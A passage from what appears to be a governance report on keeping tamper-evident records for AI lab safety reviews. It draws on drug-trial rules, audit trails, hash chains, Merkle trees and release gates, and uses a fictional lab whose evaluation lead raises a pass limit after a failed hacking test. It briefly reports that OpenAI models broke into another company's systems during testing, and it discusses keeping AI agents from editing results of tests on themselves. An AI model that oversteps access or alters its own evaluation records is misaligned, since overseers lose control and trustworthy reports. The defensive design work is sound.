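Separate percentages for each feature also have a problem, because they weight all records equally. Suppose a fourth feature, D, has every record except the decision record. It scores 95%, well above B, although there is no evidence that anyone with authority agreed to release it. The other 19 records might show excellent tests and a thoughtful discussion, but the panel could still have refused the feature. A feature that lacks only its minutes would also score 95%, and it could have a valid approval. Even a score of 100% does not mean that a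 feature passed, since a complete file can contain a signed refusal.

The approval for D may exist and simply be lost, in which case the lab should look for it. Until someone finds it, the accurate report to the board is "no approval on file", however full the rest of the file is. The board should see the records that decide the matter first, and the count only after them:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
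|---|---|---|---|
| Decision or exemption | Approved | Approved on a condition | Missing |
| Proof of conditions | None needed | Missing | Missing |
| Live settings checked | Match | Missing | Missing |
| Other records filed | 17 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

Timeliness needs a separate measure because staff can fill a neglected file in a weekend. At one sponsor that MHRA inspected in 2016–17, the audit trails of all five electronic TMFs under review showed that staff had uploaded many documents after receiving notice of the inspection. This means that nobody had kept the files up to date, though it is not evidence that anyone falsified documents.

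A lab can measure timeliness as the share of records due so far that staff filed by their deadlines. Suppose B has 14 of the 20 records due, and 12 of those were filed on time. The result is 60%. Dividing by the 14 filed records instead would give 86%, because it would leave out the six missing ones.

### What the file costs and when a short one will do

Twenty records for every feature may seem like a lot to a company that changes its products daily. Staff who spend time on forms have less time for testing and may start to treat the forms as the goal. Drug regulators take this objection seriously. Under E6(R3), the work a trial requires should be proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data, and sponsors should avoid "unnecessary complexity, procedures and data collection".

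Collecting too much can also make a file harder to use. One sponsor in 2016–17 had duplicate documents, some under different names, and many different documents with the same name. During a four-day inspection, its own experts took two days to find some of the records inspectors requested, and never found others. EMA tells sponsors to avoid unnecessary duplication, and a document that applies to several trials needs to be filed only once.

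MHRA's reports show more clearly how much work it takes to repair a bad file than to keep a good one. The clearest example is the contract research organisation that spent four months adding more than 8,000 documents to two files, although many of those documents would have taken time to file anyway. Late work is probably also less reliable, because people forget details and change jobs.

A rough calculation for version 4.1 suggests that filing is a small part of the burden. The three features have 60 lines in total, but two records are shared by all three, which leaves 56 separate documents. The deployment system writes three of these. If each of the other 53 took ten minutes to file, filing would take about nine hours. The tests, the safety argument and the panel's meetings would take far longer, but a lab that reviews its features properly has to do that work anyway. The ten minutes is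 an assumption, which a lab could replace by timing the filing for a few releases.

Many releases need much less than the full file:

| Release | Records needed |
|---|---|
| New menu wording, under a standing exemption | One: an automatic log entry with the exemption's number |
| Bug fix to an approved feature, with the same users, tools and safeguards | Five: description, exemption record, version and configuration, a targeted test, and the log entry |
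| New feature, tool or group of users, customer fine-tuning, a weaker safeguard or a more capable model | All 20 |

A product team in a hurry will tend to choose a row that requires few records. Under E6(R3), sponsors don't have to document how they judged whether a record was essential. EMA's 2018 guideline, written for the previous version of E6, requires sponsors of trials with reduced documentation to put their reasons in the TMF. This stricter rule suits a lab better. Someone outside the product team should choose the row and sign a written reason, so that a director can later disagree with it.

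If C had been a minor change, as its product team believed, it would have needed only five records. It would have had one of them, the automatic log entry, but the exemption record would still have been missing.

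## Recording who decided what and when

Feature B's review file could contain all 20 of its records and still mislead a director if someone had edited a test result later or signed with a colleague's login. Drug regulators have detailed rules against this because a change to an electronic record can be invisible, unlike a crossing-out on paper. A lab has the same problem because its test results, approvals and release settings are nearly all electronic.

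### What an electronic signature has to show

The main American rules are known as Part 11. eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the US government's online text of them, sets out when the FDA will accept an electronic record in place of paper. Five of its requirements would be useful to a lab:

- The system keeps a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value.
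- A signed record shows the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.
- The signature stays linked to its record, so that nobody can easily copy it onto another one.
- Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company has checked.
- Only authorised people can sign or alter a record, and where appropriate the system makes them take the steps in the right order.

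The stated meaning of a signature is easy to overlook. If only the panel chair's name is at the bottom of B's test report, the chair may have written the report, read it or approved the release. Someone preparing a slide for the board could honestly mistake one of these for another.

Since 2003 the FDA has used its discretion in enforcing several of these requirements, including the time-stamped audit trail, as its *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) explains. Companies can base some decisions about audit trails on a documented risk assessment, but must still meet the underlying rules on keeping records. The FDA expects any audit trail to show who made each change, when they made it, the old and new values, and the reason if applicable. The trail needs to record deliberate actions such as saving or submitting, but not every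 keystroke.

### The ten attributes of a good record

Regulators use the acronym ALCOA for the qualities they want in a record, which should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) applies these five criteria to drug manufacturing. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) also adds traceable and calls the result ALCOA++.

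| Attribute | What it requires | How a record for B could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | It shows which person or system produced it | The whole evaluation team uploads results from one login |
| Legible | People can still read it in context | The results open only in software the lab no longer has |
| Contemporaneous | Someone made it at the time of the event | The secretary writes up the 9 March meeting from memory on 20 March |
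| Original | It is the first capture, or a verified copy | The file holds a screenshot, and the test log is gone |
| Accurate | It matches what happened | Someone types 36 completed tasks instead of 46 |
| Complete | It has everything needed to reconstruct the event | Two earlier test runs are missing |
| Consistent | Definitions stay the same and entries don't contradict each other | One report counts half-finished tasks and another doesn't |
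| Enduring | It lasts for the whole retention period | The chat system deletes messages after 90 days |
| Available | Reviewers can get it when they need it | Only a former employee can open the folder |
| Traceable | Any change is visible, along with the original entry | The pass limit is 25%, with no sign that it used to be 20% |

To check most of these, a director needs the document's metadata, the information about a record such as its time, author and earlier versions. A PDF of B's results looks the same whether the system saved the figures automatically or someone typed them in a week later, so the lab has to keep the metadata along with the document.

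### Shared logins and powerful administrators

If five people share a login, an audit trail can show that the login changed a result but not who used it. The FDA therefore accepts shared accounts only for viewing records, and EMA calls group accounts "unacceptable". Evaluation teams often run their tests from a common account because it is convenient. A lab can keep that account for the machines, as long as people use their own accounts when they start a run or change a setting.

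Administrators are a more serious risk. EMA points out that they may be able to change the system's clock, switch off the audit trail or edit the underlying database without leaving an entry. It wants them to be independent of the people who run the trial and produce its data, and it wants different people to administer the application and its database. If an administrator can switch off the audit trail, doing so should automatically create a log entry.

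The engineers who build an evaluation often administer the system that stores its results, and they may be under pressure to get the model released. Moving the administrator rights to the security team would delay repairs somewhat when something breaks. That delay seems acceptable for the few systems that hold test results, decisions and release settings, but it would be excessive for every research notebook.

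### Changes that nobody could explain

The clearest example of poor control over changes comes from a group of trials in which patients kept electronic diaries of their doses, bleeding episodes and response to treatment. In 2013–14, MHRA found that hospital staff had requested changes to patients' entries and that the study databases had accepted them. Nobody had recorded at the time why the entry needed changing or what staff had discussed with the patient or caregiver. Four trials used the diary data directly in their key results, and MHRA graded the finding as critical.

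Inspectors returned in 2015–16 and found many of the same faults. At one trial site, MHRA counted 562 queries about patients' data across three trials. The sponsor had accepted most of the requested changes, including some without enough evidence from the original records. Its plans required a monthly review of edited diary entries, but nobody was doing it. Some staff also wrongly had the access rights of a site's principal investigator.

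Many of those changes may have been correct, since patients do press the wrong button. The queries had generated forms documenting the requests, but the forms didn't show that the patients' first answers were wrong. Without such evidence, MHRA considered the data unreliable. If someone at a lab corrects a test score, the record should likewise link to the log or transcript that shows the error.

Another sponsor inspected that year could not produce the audit trails for two trials' treatment-management systems during the inspection. When the trails arrived, they had no time stamps for users' actions, so an inspector could not have used them to work out the order of events. To prevent this, EMA wants the system to record the time automatically from an external standard, with the time zone, and to stop users from changing the clock.

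Changes made after the data are supposed to be final also need watching. In 2008–09, MHRA found that a sponsor had altered its trial database after "database lock", when staff freeze the data for analysis, and it was unclear what had changed. The sponsor later investigated and confirmed that the changes had not affected the results, but it had to send amended documents to EMA, which was already considering the data.

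A lab's equivalent of database lock is the moment the panel signs. The FDA requires the audit trail to include any later change to a signed record. The EMA also expects the signature to become visibly invalid if anyone changes the record's contents. A lab should do the same with B's decision record, so that nobody can edit the condition about the filter and keep a valid signature.

### Reading the audit trail before signing

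An audit trail can help stop a bad release only if someone reads it beforehand, though an unread one may still help an investigator years later. The FDA compares reading an audit trail to checking the crossed-out entries on a paper record. It expects the people who review a record to review its audit trail too, and to do so before a batch of drugs is released if they must review the data by then. The EMA wants regular checks that focus on critical data and look for warning signs such as entries at odd hours or unauthorised access.

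Nobody on a safety panel has time to read every log entry, so the secretary could give members a list of changes to pass limits, results, scope and conditions since the test plan was approved. For a feature like B, this list might fit on one page.

The European Union is also rewriting Annex 11, its rules for computer systems in drug manufacturing. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reports that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on a new draft of Annex 11, revised documentation rules and a new Annex 22 on AI. The Annex 11 draft includes tamper-evident audit trails linked to users, separation of duties and periodic system reviews, according to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*.

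The work has taken longer than planned. *EMA's Plans for the next three Years* gave early 2026 as the date for the final text on documentation, which was to proceed in parallel with Annex 11. GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for Annex 11. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that by April the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. A lab doesn't need to wait for the final text, because EMA's guideline for clinical trials already covers all three additions.

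### Applying the rules to a lab's systems

Most records behind a safety review come from software that engineers chose for speed and convenience. The table gives a rule for each of four common systems.

| System | What could go wrong | Rule for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | Someone repeats a test until the model passes and files only the last run | The system numbers and saves every run from the moment it starts, with the model version, settings and account |
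| Experiment tracker, which stores settings and results | A researcher deletes a run or overwrites a score | Researchers can add a correction with a reason, but cannot delete anything used in a safety review |
| Chat and email | "Looks good" about one test becomes approval of the release | A message is not an approval until the person with authority signs the decision record |
| Deployment flags, which switch features and safeguards on or off for groups of users | Someone turns off B's filter for business accounts | Each change logs the account, time, old and new settings, and decision number |

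Drug manufacturers call the first problem "testing into compliance". The FDA prohibits a company from testing different samples until one passes. It also objects when a company hides the practice by testing real samples and calling the test a preparation run. An evaluation team could hide failed runs in much the same way by labelling them "debugging".

Some failed runs are meaningless, for instance because a server crashed halfway through. The FDA lets a company disregard a result if the company documents a scientific justification, but the original result has to stay in the full record. This is a good rule for an AI lab too, because it lets the team disregard broken tests but not decide privately which ones were broken.

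### Decisions taken in meetings and messages

People often make a decision in conversation and record it later, if at all. The FDA treats an email authorising the release of a batch as a record that it can inspect. But according to the FDA's later guidance, Part 11 does not cover email or text messages as methods of communication, and companies must judge whether a method is secure enough. A lab should therefore keep such messages as evidence and record the decision in a system with proper controls.

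One university trials unit settled questions about its data by email, and MHRA inspectors could not confirm that the investigator had authorised every database change in advance. Staff had made some changes before the investigator approved them. The inspectors also criticised the unit's use of "self-evident corrections", which staff considered too obvious to need approval.

A lab could use the following procedure:

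1. Before a meeting ends, the secretary reads the decision aloud, including any condition, and enters it in the decision record the same day.
2. The person with authority signs from their own account, under a sentence such as "I approve this release on the condition stated above."
3. The secretary attaches any messages that the decision relies on, with the senders, times and surrounding conversation.
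4. If someone enters the decision later, the record shows both the date of the decision and the date of the entry.

Suppose the panel chair writes in a chat, "B is fine as long as the filter is on everywhere," and the product manager tells a colleague only that B is fine. The person writing the board's slide then hears about the approval without the condition. If the chair has to sign the exact wording, that person can copy it from the signed record. The lab would also need to turn off disappearing messages in any channel where people discuss releases.

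EMA normally expects changes to a system to be approved before users receive them, except when a change removes an immediate hazard to patients. Similarly, the engineer on duty at a lab should be able to switch off a dangerous feature at once and explain afterwards, but should still need a signature before switching off a safeguard.

### A pass limit that moved the day before sign-off

Suppose the capability report behind B's approval includes a test of 200 practice hacking tasks. With B's tools, the model completed 46 of them, or 23%. A lower score is safer, and the test plan sets the highest passing score. The FDA gives the example that the number "23" means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. A director likewise needs to know what the 23% measures, which model version was tested, and whether the filter was on.

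Without an audit trail, the record on the day of the sign-off looks like this:

| Test | Version | Filter | Result | Pass limit | Outcome | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice hacking tasks | 4.1 with B's tools | Off | 23% | 25% | Pass | Panel chair, 9 March |

With an audit trail, the same record has a history:

| Time (UTC) | Account | Action | Old value | New value | Reason given |
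|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Feb, 10:12 | Evaluation lead | Set pass limit | – | 20% | Approved test plan |
| 26 Feb, 16:40 | Test system (machine) | Saved result | – | 23% (46 of 200) | Automatic |
| 26 Feb, 16:40 | Test system (machine) | Set outcome | – | Fail | Automatic |
| 8 March, 21:47 | Evaluation lead | Changed pass limit | 20% | 25% | "Limit updated" |
| 8 March, 21:47 | Test system (machine) | Changed outcome | Fail | Pass | Automatic |
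| 9 March, 11:05 | Panel chair | Signed as approval | – | Approved on a condition | Decision 118 |

Every entry in the first table is true, but the table doesn't show the most important fact about the test. B failed under the limit the lab had chosen in advance, and passed only because the evaluation lead raised the limit ten days after seeing the result. Raising the limit had the same effect as testing into compliance, but didn't require another test.

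The evaluation lead may have had a good reason, but "Limit updated" doesn't record it. Perhaps the security team decided that some tasks were too easy to indicate danger. With only 200 tasks, the margin of error is also about six percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could be below 20% or above 25%. But the evaluation lead could have calculated that margin in February.

EMA's rules for testing trial software suggest how to prevent this. Someone has to approve each test beforehand, including the result that will count as acceptable, and where possible the tester should not be the person who wrote the test. A lab's system could lock the pass limit when the first run starts. To change it afterwards, someone outside both the evaluation and product teams would have to give a signed reason, and the report would give both outcomes: "Failed at 20%, the limit set before the test.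 Passed at 25%, the limit set afterwards." The panel could still approve B, but it would know that B had failed under the original limit.

Small adjustments should be treated the same way as large ones. In one trial that MHRA inspected in 2015–16, someone rounded a patient's body mass index up from 29.98 to 30 so that the patient could take part. The difference is medically trivial, but if staff can round any figure that is close to the limit, they are in effect changing the limit set in the protocol.

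### When an AI agent writes the record

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence, can run B's tests, score them, draft the report and summarise the panel's meeting, but its output still needs an author. In clinical trials, the FDA already allows the "data originator" to be a person, a computer system or a device. For example, a glucose sensor that sends its readings automatically is their originator. The sponsor keeps a list of all authorised originators. The EMA also wants machine accounts to be easy to tell apart from human ones.

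Under this approach, the agent is the author of whatever it writes, so the record should name the agent, its model version and its instructions, along with the person who assigned the task and is responsible for the result. If the agent summarises a reviewer's objection, the reviewer should confirm the summary, because an error could make the objection look like agreement.

The agent should not sign anything. Under Part 11, a signature belongs to one individual, so an agent that uses a manager's credentials makes it unclear who signed, as a shared login does. An agent also shouldn't be able to edit the results of tests on itself or closely related models, just as administrators shouldn't edit the data on which they are judged. A written instruction not to edit the results would be weak protection, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing.

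A human signature on an AI-written report means that the signer has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. For EMA, an investigator's signature similarly confirms, among other things, that the data are accurate, complete and original. EMA also says that one signature just before database lock is rarely enough and that signing in batches undermines the review. The audit trail will show if an executive signs 40 AI-drafted records in three minutes.

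The signer should also write down what they checked. "I compared 20 of the 200 task transcripts with their scores" is more informative than "reviewed" because a reader can judge how likely the check was to catch errors. For example, if the agent had scored 20 of the 200 tasks wrongly, a random check of 20 would find none of the errors about 11% of the time.

The agent should leave some fields blank for the reviewers. EMA generally forbids sponsors to fill in data fields in advance, and a fluent AI draft of the panel's reasons has a similar drawback, since a busy reviewer may accept it without thinking. The agent could assemble the list of evidence while the reviewers write the reasons and any dissent themselves.

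Regulators have not settled how far to allow such tools. EMA's guideline leaves detailed requirements for AI to a possible future annex. In the consultation on Annex 22, many respondents opposed a categorical ban on large language models in drug manufacturing and wanted risk-based rules. Paris reports that EMA planned an expert workshop on the question for the end of June 2026.

### When an unaltered record is wrong

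Provided nobody can tamper with the audit trail, these controls help establish who made a record and whether anyone has changed it, but not whether it is true. If a server that half the hacking tasks relied on was down on 26 February, the 23% would still have an author, a time stamp and a valid signature, but it would badly understate what the model can do.

The audit trail also omits anything that happened outside the system. It lists the evaluation lead as the person who raised B's limit, but an executive may have asked for the change in person. A director can still use the entry to decide whom to question. To find out whether 23% is right, someone has to examine the tasks and rerun the test.

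## Making later changes to the records detectable

An administrator with access to the database behind B's audit trail could delete the entry that shows the pass limit rising from 20% to 25%, or rewrite the first entry so that the limit appears to have been 25% since February. Access controls make this harder, but a director still has to trust the people who run them. Simple cryptographic tools can expose such a change if someone outside the lab holds a small piece of evidence.

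### What a hash can show

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes, whether the file is a one-line note or an entire model:

**hash = H(file)**

The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes "20%" to "25%" in B's test plan, the hash changes completely. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A director who noted the test plan's hash on 18 February could therefore recompute it in March and see whether the plan had changed. A hash does not show what changed, so the lab has to keep the original file too.

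A hash can reveal the contents of a very short record. If a record contains only "approved" or "refused", anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and see which one matches. The lab can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

### Linking the entries in a chain

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before:

**hash of entry n = H(entry n + hash of entry n − 1)**

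The plus sign means that the computer joins the two pieces of data end to end. Here is B's audit trail as a chain, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 Feb: pass limit set to 20% | (start) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 26 Feb: result 23%, fail | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | 8 March: pass limit changed to 25% | b04a | 52f9 |
| 4 | 9 March: panel chair signs decision 118 | 52f9 | e83d |

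If someone edits entry 1, its hash changes from 7c1e and no longer matches the value in entry 2. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later hash, which a computer can do quickly. A chain on its own therefore exposes a careless edit but not one made by an administrator who rebuilds the rest of the log. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain.

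The remedy is to give the latest hash, e83d, to someone the administrator cannot influence. It depends on all four entries, so no rebuilt or shortened chain will end in it.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an old entry against the latest hash in a chain, a director would need every later entry as well. That is slow in a long log, and many of those entries may be confidential. A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it with two formulas:

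**leaf = H(0 + entry)**

**parent = H(1 + left child + right child)**

The labels 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a parent as an entry. With B's four entries, the computer makes four leaves, combines them into two parents, and combines the parents into the root. To prove that decision 118 is in the log, the lab gives the director entry 4, the leaf for entry 3, and the parent of entries 1 and 2. The director computes the leaf for entry 4, combines it with the leaf for entry 3, combines the result with the other parent, and compares the answer with the root that an outsider holds. This inclusion proof works without showing the director the other three entries.

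Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. That is 640 bytes, roughly as much data as a hundred words of text. A similar proof, of at most 21 hashes for this log, shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, unchanged. This makes the log append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot alter or remove existing ones unnoticed.

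Making later changes detectable takes little computing power. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle log for small connected devices that handled more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records. A lab's entries would be longer, but its computers are far more powerful.

### Trusted timestamps and outside lodging

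A lab's own clock is weak evidence of when a record existed. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes how an independent authority can supply the time instead. The lab sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the record itself. The token proves that the record existed by that time, but the record could still be false or have been written much earlier.

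Anyone who steals a timestamping authority's signing key can produce false backdated tokens, so Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again before the keys used to sign them become too weak. A lab that keeps review files for many years would have to plan for this.

An outside party should hold the hashes because a lab may one day be in a dispute about its own records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks rely on trusting Amazon and fail if Amazon is one of the disputing parties. Suppose our fictional lab computes the root of its log every midnight, has it timestamped, and sends it to an outside custodian such as an audit firm. On 20 March, someone wants the log to show that B's limit had been 25% since 18 February. They have two options:

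- They can change the February entry. The log then no longer matches any of the roughly 30 hashes that the custodian has received since that night.
- They can add a new entry at the end and date it 18 February. The hash lodged on the night of 19 March doesn't cover this entry, so it cannot have existed in February.

A backdated entry goes undetected only if the lab lodged no hash between the entry's false time and the time someone actually wrote it. If the lab lodges a hash every midnight, both times must fall on the same day for the entry to go undetected, so nobody can secretly backdate an entry by more than about 24 hours. If the lab misses a night, the limit becomes 48 hours.

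Lodging a hash once a day is often enough for most of a review but not for a launch. A product manager could release a feature at 10 a.m., get the approval that afternoon, and have it backdated to 9 a.m. The lab should therefore lodge an extra hash just before each release.

The custodian's copy is useful only if somebody compares it with the log. A lab could also keep two logs and show one to the board and the other to a regulator. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent this. The board, the regulator and the custodian can reduce the risk by checking that they all hold the same hash for the same night.

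### Tying an approval to what the reviewers examined

Decision 118 approves "version 4.1 with web browser, code tool and cyberattack filter", but engineers can change a system without changing its name. Adding hashes to the description identifies exactly which system the decision covers.

| Item in B's manifest | What the lab hashes | A change it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Every weight file of version 4.1 | Someone trained the model further |
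| System prompt, the model's standing instructions | The exact text | Someone deleted an instruction |
| Tools | Settings for the browser and code tool | The code tool gained access to more systems |
| Safeguard settings | Filter version, sensitivity and groups of accounts | The filter is off for businesses |
| Evaluation code | The 200 hacking tasks and the scoring program | Someone substituted easier tasks |

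The lab lists these five hashes in a manifest and hashes the manifest. The panel chair then signs a decision record containing the manifest's hash, so the signature covers all five items.

A standard already exists for much of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signed list of hashes that can cover a model's weights, configuration files and datasets. Google (2025) recommends checking the signature whenever a model changes hands, including when engineers choose it for an application. It also warns that the signature's guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. If an intruder alters the weights before signing, the signature will be valid for the altered model.

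Hashes are also sensitive to changes that don't matter. Putting the same settings in a different order produces a new hash, so the lab needs a fixed format. The lab should also leave out settings that change constantly and don't affect safety, such as the number of servers. Someone outside the product team should decide what to leave out.

A matching manifest shows what the lab meant to run, but checking what customers actually receive is harder. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that audits a small fraction of requests for signs that a provider has substituted another model, used a cheaper compressed version or overcharged. In experiments, it reduced throughput by less than 1%. The method looks for ways a provider might cheat to save money, so a lab would still need a separate test for a missing safety filter.

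### How a release gate works

A release gate is a technical control that blocks deployment unless a valid decision record exists. Google has for years used a similar check in Borg, the system that runs its software. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains that before starting a program, Borg verifies that the program's code and settings meet the policy for that service, which normally requires review by a second engineer. Borg blocks a program that fails, even if the employee deploying it is otherwise authorised to do so. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg handles more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, so scale is not a good reason for an AI lab to do without a gate.

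Google's gate mainly checks where software came from and whether someone reviewed it, not whether a safety panel approved it. Google also makes an exception for the iterative development of machine learning code, where it uses other controls. A frontier lab would have to add its own rules for releases. Before turning on a feature, the gate would check that:

1. the log contains a signed decision or exemption record, with a valid inclusion proof
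2. the hashes of the weights, prompt, tools and safeguard settings match the record
3. the feature and users are within the record's scope
4. every condition due by launch has signed proof
5. the approval has not expired.

Feature A passes all five checks. The gate blocks B because its launch settings turn the filter off for business accounts, which does not match the manifest. The product team can switch the filter on or ask the panel for a new decision. C fails the first check because turning it on changes a deployment setting, and the gate blocks any change without a record.

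Settings can also change after launch. Google's system checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the responsible team when a program stops complying. A daily check like this could have caught Anthropic's missing filters long before 11 months had passed, if it had covered the contractors' traffic.

A gate covers only the systems that go through it, so OpenAI's gate would not have stopped Microsoft from testing GPT-4 in India on Microsoft's own servers. A lab can partly solve this by treating the transfer of a model to a partner as a release and by contractually requiring the partner to use the same check.

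Enforcing a strict gate immediately could block many legitimate releases. Google Cloud sells a version of Google's system to other companies, and its *Key concepts* describes a "dry run" mode that records violations but lets the deployment proceed. Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting this way. They also report that when Google relied on monitoring, its staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them, so it now typically enforces the rules on new projects almost from the start. A lab should set an end date for its dry run, since a gate that only records violations would have let C through.

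### Overriding the gate in an emergency

Engineers sometimes need to bypass the gate because a repair can't wait for review or the gate itself has broken. Google lets engineers override its internal gate if they submit a justification. The system logs the override with a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes the commercial version, in which an engineer overrides the gate by adding a label to the deployment file. The system logs the override automatically, even if the deployment would have passed, but customers have to set up any alerts themselves.

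A lab's override should be harder to use than this label, because a launch deadline can feel like an emergency. For releases that carry severe risks, it could require:

- signatures from two people, one of them outside the product team
- a written reason and the manifest of what they deployed
- an immediate alert to the safety office and the board's secretary
- automatic expiry after 24 hours unless the panel approves the change
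- a list of all overrides in the next board papers.

Switching off a dangerous feature should not require any of this. One override a year suggests that the procedure is reserved for real emergencies, while one a week suggests that the gate is too strict or that product teams are avoiding it.

### An audit trail designed for language models

Ojewale and colleagues give the most complete proposal for logging all these events. Their audit trail covers a language model from training through daily operation, and the decision record above is based on its decision entries.

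| Stage | Events to record |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | Data sources and filtering, training runs, approvals and released versions |
| Choosing a model to build on | Version, licence, intended uses and owner |
| Adapting and testing it | Start and end of fine-tuning, saved versions, test results, decision that it is ready |
| Deployment | Launches, changes in who has access, new prompts or settings, rollbacks |
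| Operation | Basic data on requests and responses, safeguards triggered, changes in performance, incidents |
| Human decisions at any stage | Approvals, waivers and attestations, which are signed statements such as "testing is complete" |

The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing tools send a record whenever an event occurs. The store layer keeps these records in a hash chain, to which a company can add signatures or outside timestamps. The use layer lets an auditor verify the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export part of it. All records share a few fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry could add stricter rules. For example, a rule requiring approval before any deployment would have flagged feature C.

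Companies that won't share their logs can exchange signed references and hashes instead. Microsoft, for example, could have sent OpenAI a signed reference to each test it launched, without revealing what users typed.

Ojewale and colleagues' software library implements part of this design. It prompts people to record their decisions, captures training runs that use popular Hugging Face software, and logs requests to a deployed model. It stores everything in a text file as a SHA-256 hash chain, and a checking function reports the first entry that doesn't match.

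They call the overhead "modest" but give no measurements of speed, storage or staff time. They illustrate the benefits with two invented cases, the bank chatbot and an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, so there is no evidence yet of how the system performs in a real investigation. They also overstate the library's protection when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. The library as built stores no hash outside the file, so someone with access to the file could rebuild the whole chain.

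The paper describes other limits. A log can show that a change came before an accident, but not that it caused the accident. Large systems can generate millions of records, and a product that combines several models needs matching identifiers across all of them. Logs may expose private data or be used to monitor employees, and somebody has to decide who can read them. The library does not encrypt its records or control access to them. The researchers call for field experiments to test whether an audit trail changes how people behave.

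A later paper, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), addresses the narrower problem of whether a recorded decision survives a crash. A lab's gate should therefore wait for confirmation that the log has permanently saved an approval before allowing the release. Otherwise, a feature could go live even though a crash had erased the only record of its approval.

### Standards a lab can already use

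A lab can use existing formats instead of inventing its own. The closest fit is an internet standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which lists release approvals and deployment records among the statements a company might log. The company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can verify the receipt later, even offline. If a statement is too sensitive to share, the company can submit its hash instead.

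SLSA (2025) is a specification for tracing software to its source. It has graded levels of protection and incorporates ideas from Google's gate. Sigstore, an open-source project, runs Rekor, a public log of software signatures. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper version of the log, and Sigstore's *Releases* shows when the project added "witnessing", in which outside parties help confirm that the log remains append-only. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that uses the new log by default.

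| Standard or service | Use in a safety review | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time-Stamp Protocol | Proving when a record existed | Internet standard since 2001; a February 2026 addition lets signed statements carry its tokens |
| Certificate Transparency | Model for an append-only log | Widely used for website certificates; version 2.0 is still labelled experimental |
| Transparency services | Logging approvals and deployments | Internet standard since June 2026 |
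| OMS | Signing a model and its related files together | Published June 2025 |
| SLSA | Tracing deployed code to its source | Version 1.2 since November 2025; two more parts in development |
| Rekor v2 | Public record of signatures | Released October 2025, with witnessing added in November |

Sigstore periodically closes one log and opens another, and advises users to keep the inclusion proof they receive when they sign. A lab should put these proofs in the review file rather than rely on requesting them years later. It should also submit only hashes to a public log. Even then, outsiders might guess from the timing that a release is close.

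### What a perfect log can miss

None of these methods detects an event that nobody logged. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company can refuse to submit its statements or submit only some of them. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt, and a release gate does the same for deployments. Neither helps with a meeting that nobody recorded or a model that runs outside the gate.

A false entry made on time passes every check, as it would in an ordinary audit trail. Cryptography could make a wrong figure look more trustworthy, because a director may take "verified" to mean that someone checked the result.

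The third gap is collusion. If the panel chair and the person who runs the log agree to record a false approval before launch, its signature and inclusion proof will be valid. Someone who stole the chair's signing key could do the same alone. The lab can make this harder by giving different people the keys for approving releases, running the log and changing the gate. Once the custodian has the night's hash, the conspirators cannot rewrite the log undetected unless the custodian helps them or nobody checks.

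### When a simple copy is enough

A lab can get much of the benefit by sending a copy of each signed decision to someone outside the review on the day it is made. This needs no special software. Unlike with a hash, a director can compare the copy with the lab's version and see exactly what changed. If the lab loses its version, the copy still exists.

| Method | Main weakness | When it is enough |
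|---|---|---|
| Copy with the board's secretary | The secretary may report to management | Lower-risk releases, where the main danger is a lost or misquoted decision |
| Copy with an outside custodian | Confidential documents leave the lab | A few dozen important decisions a year |
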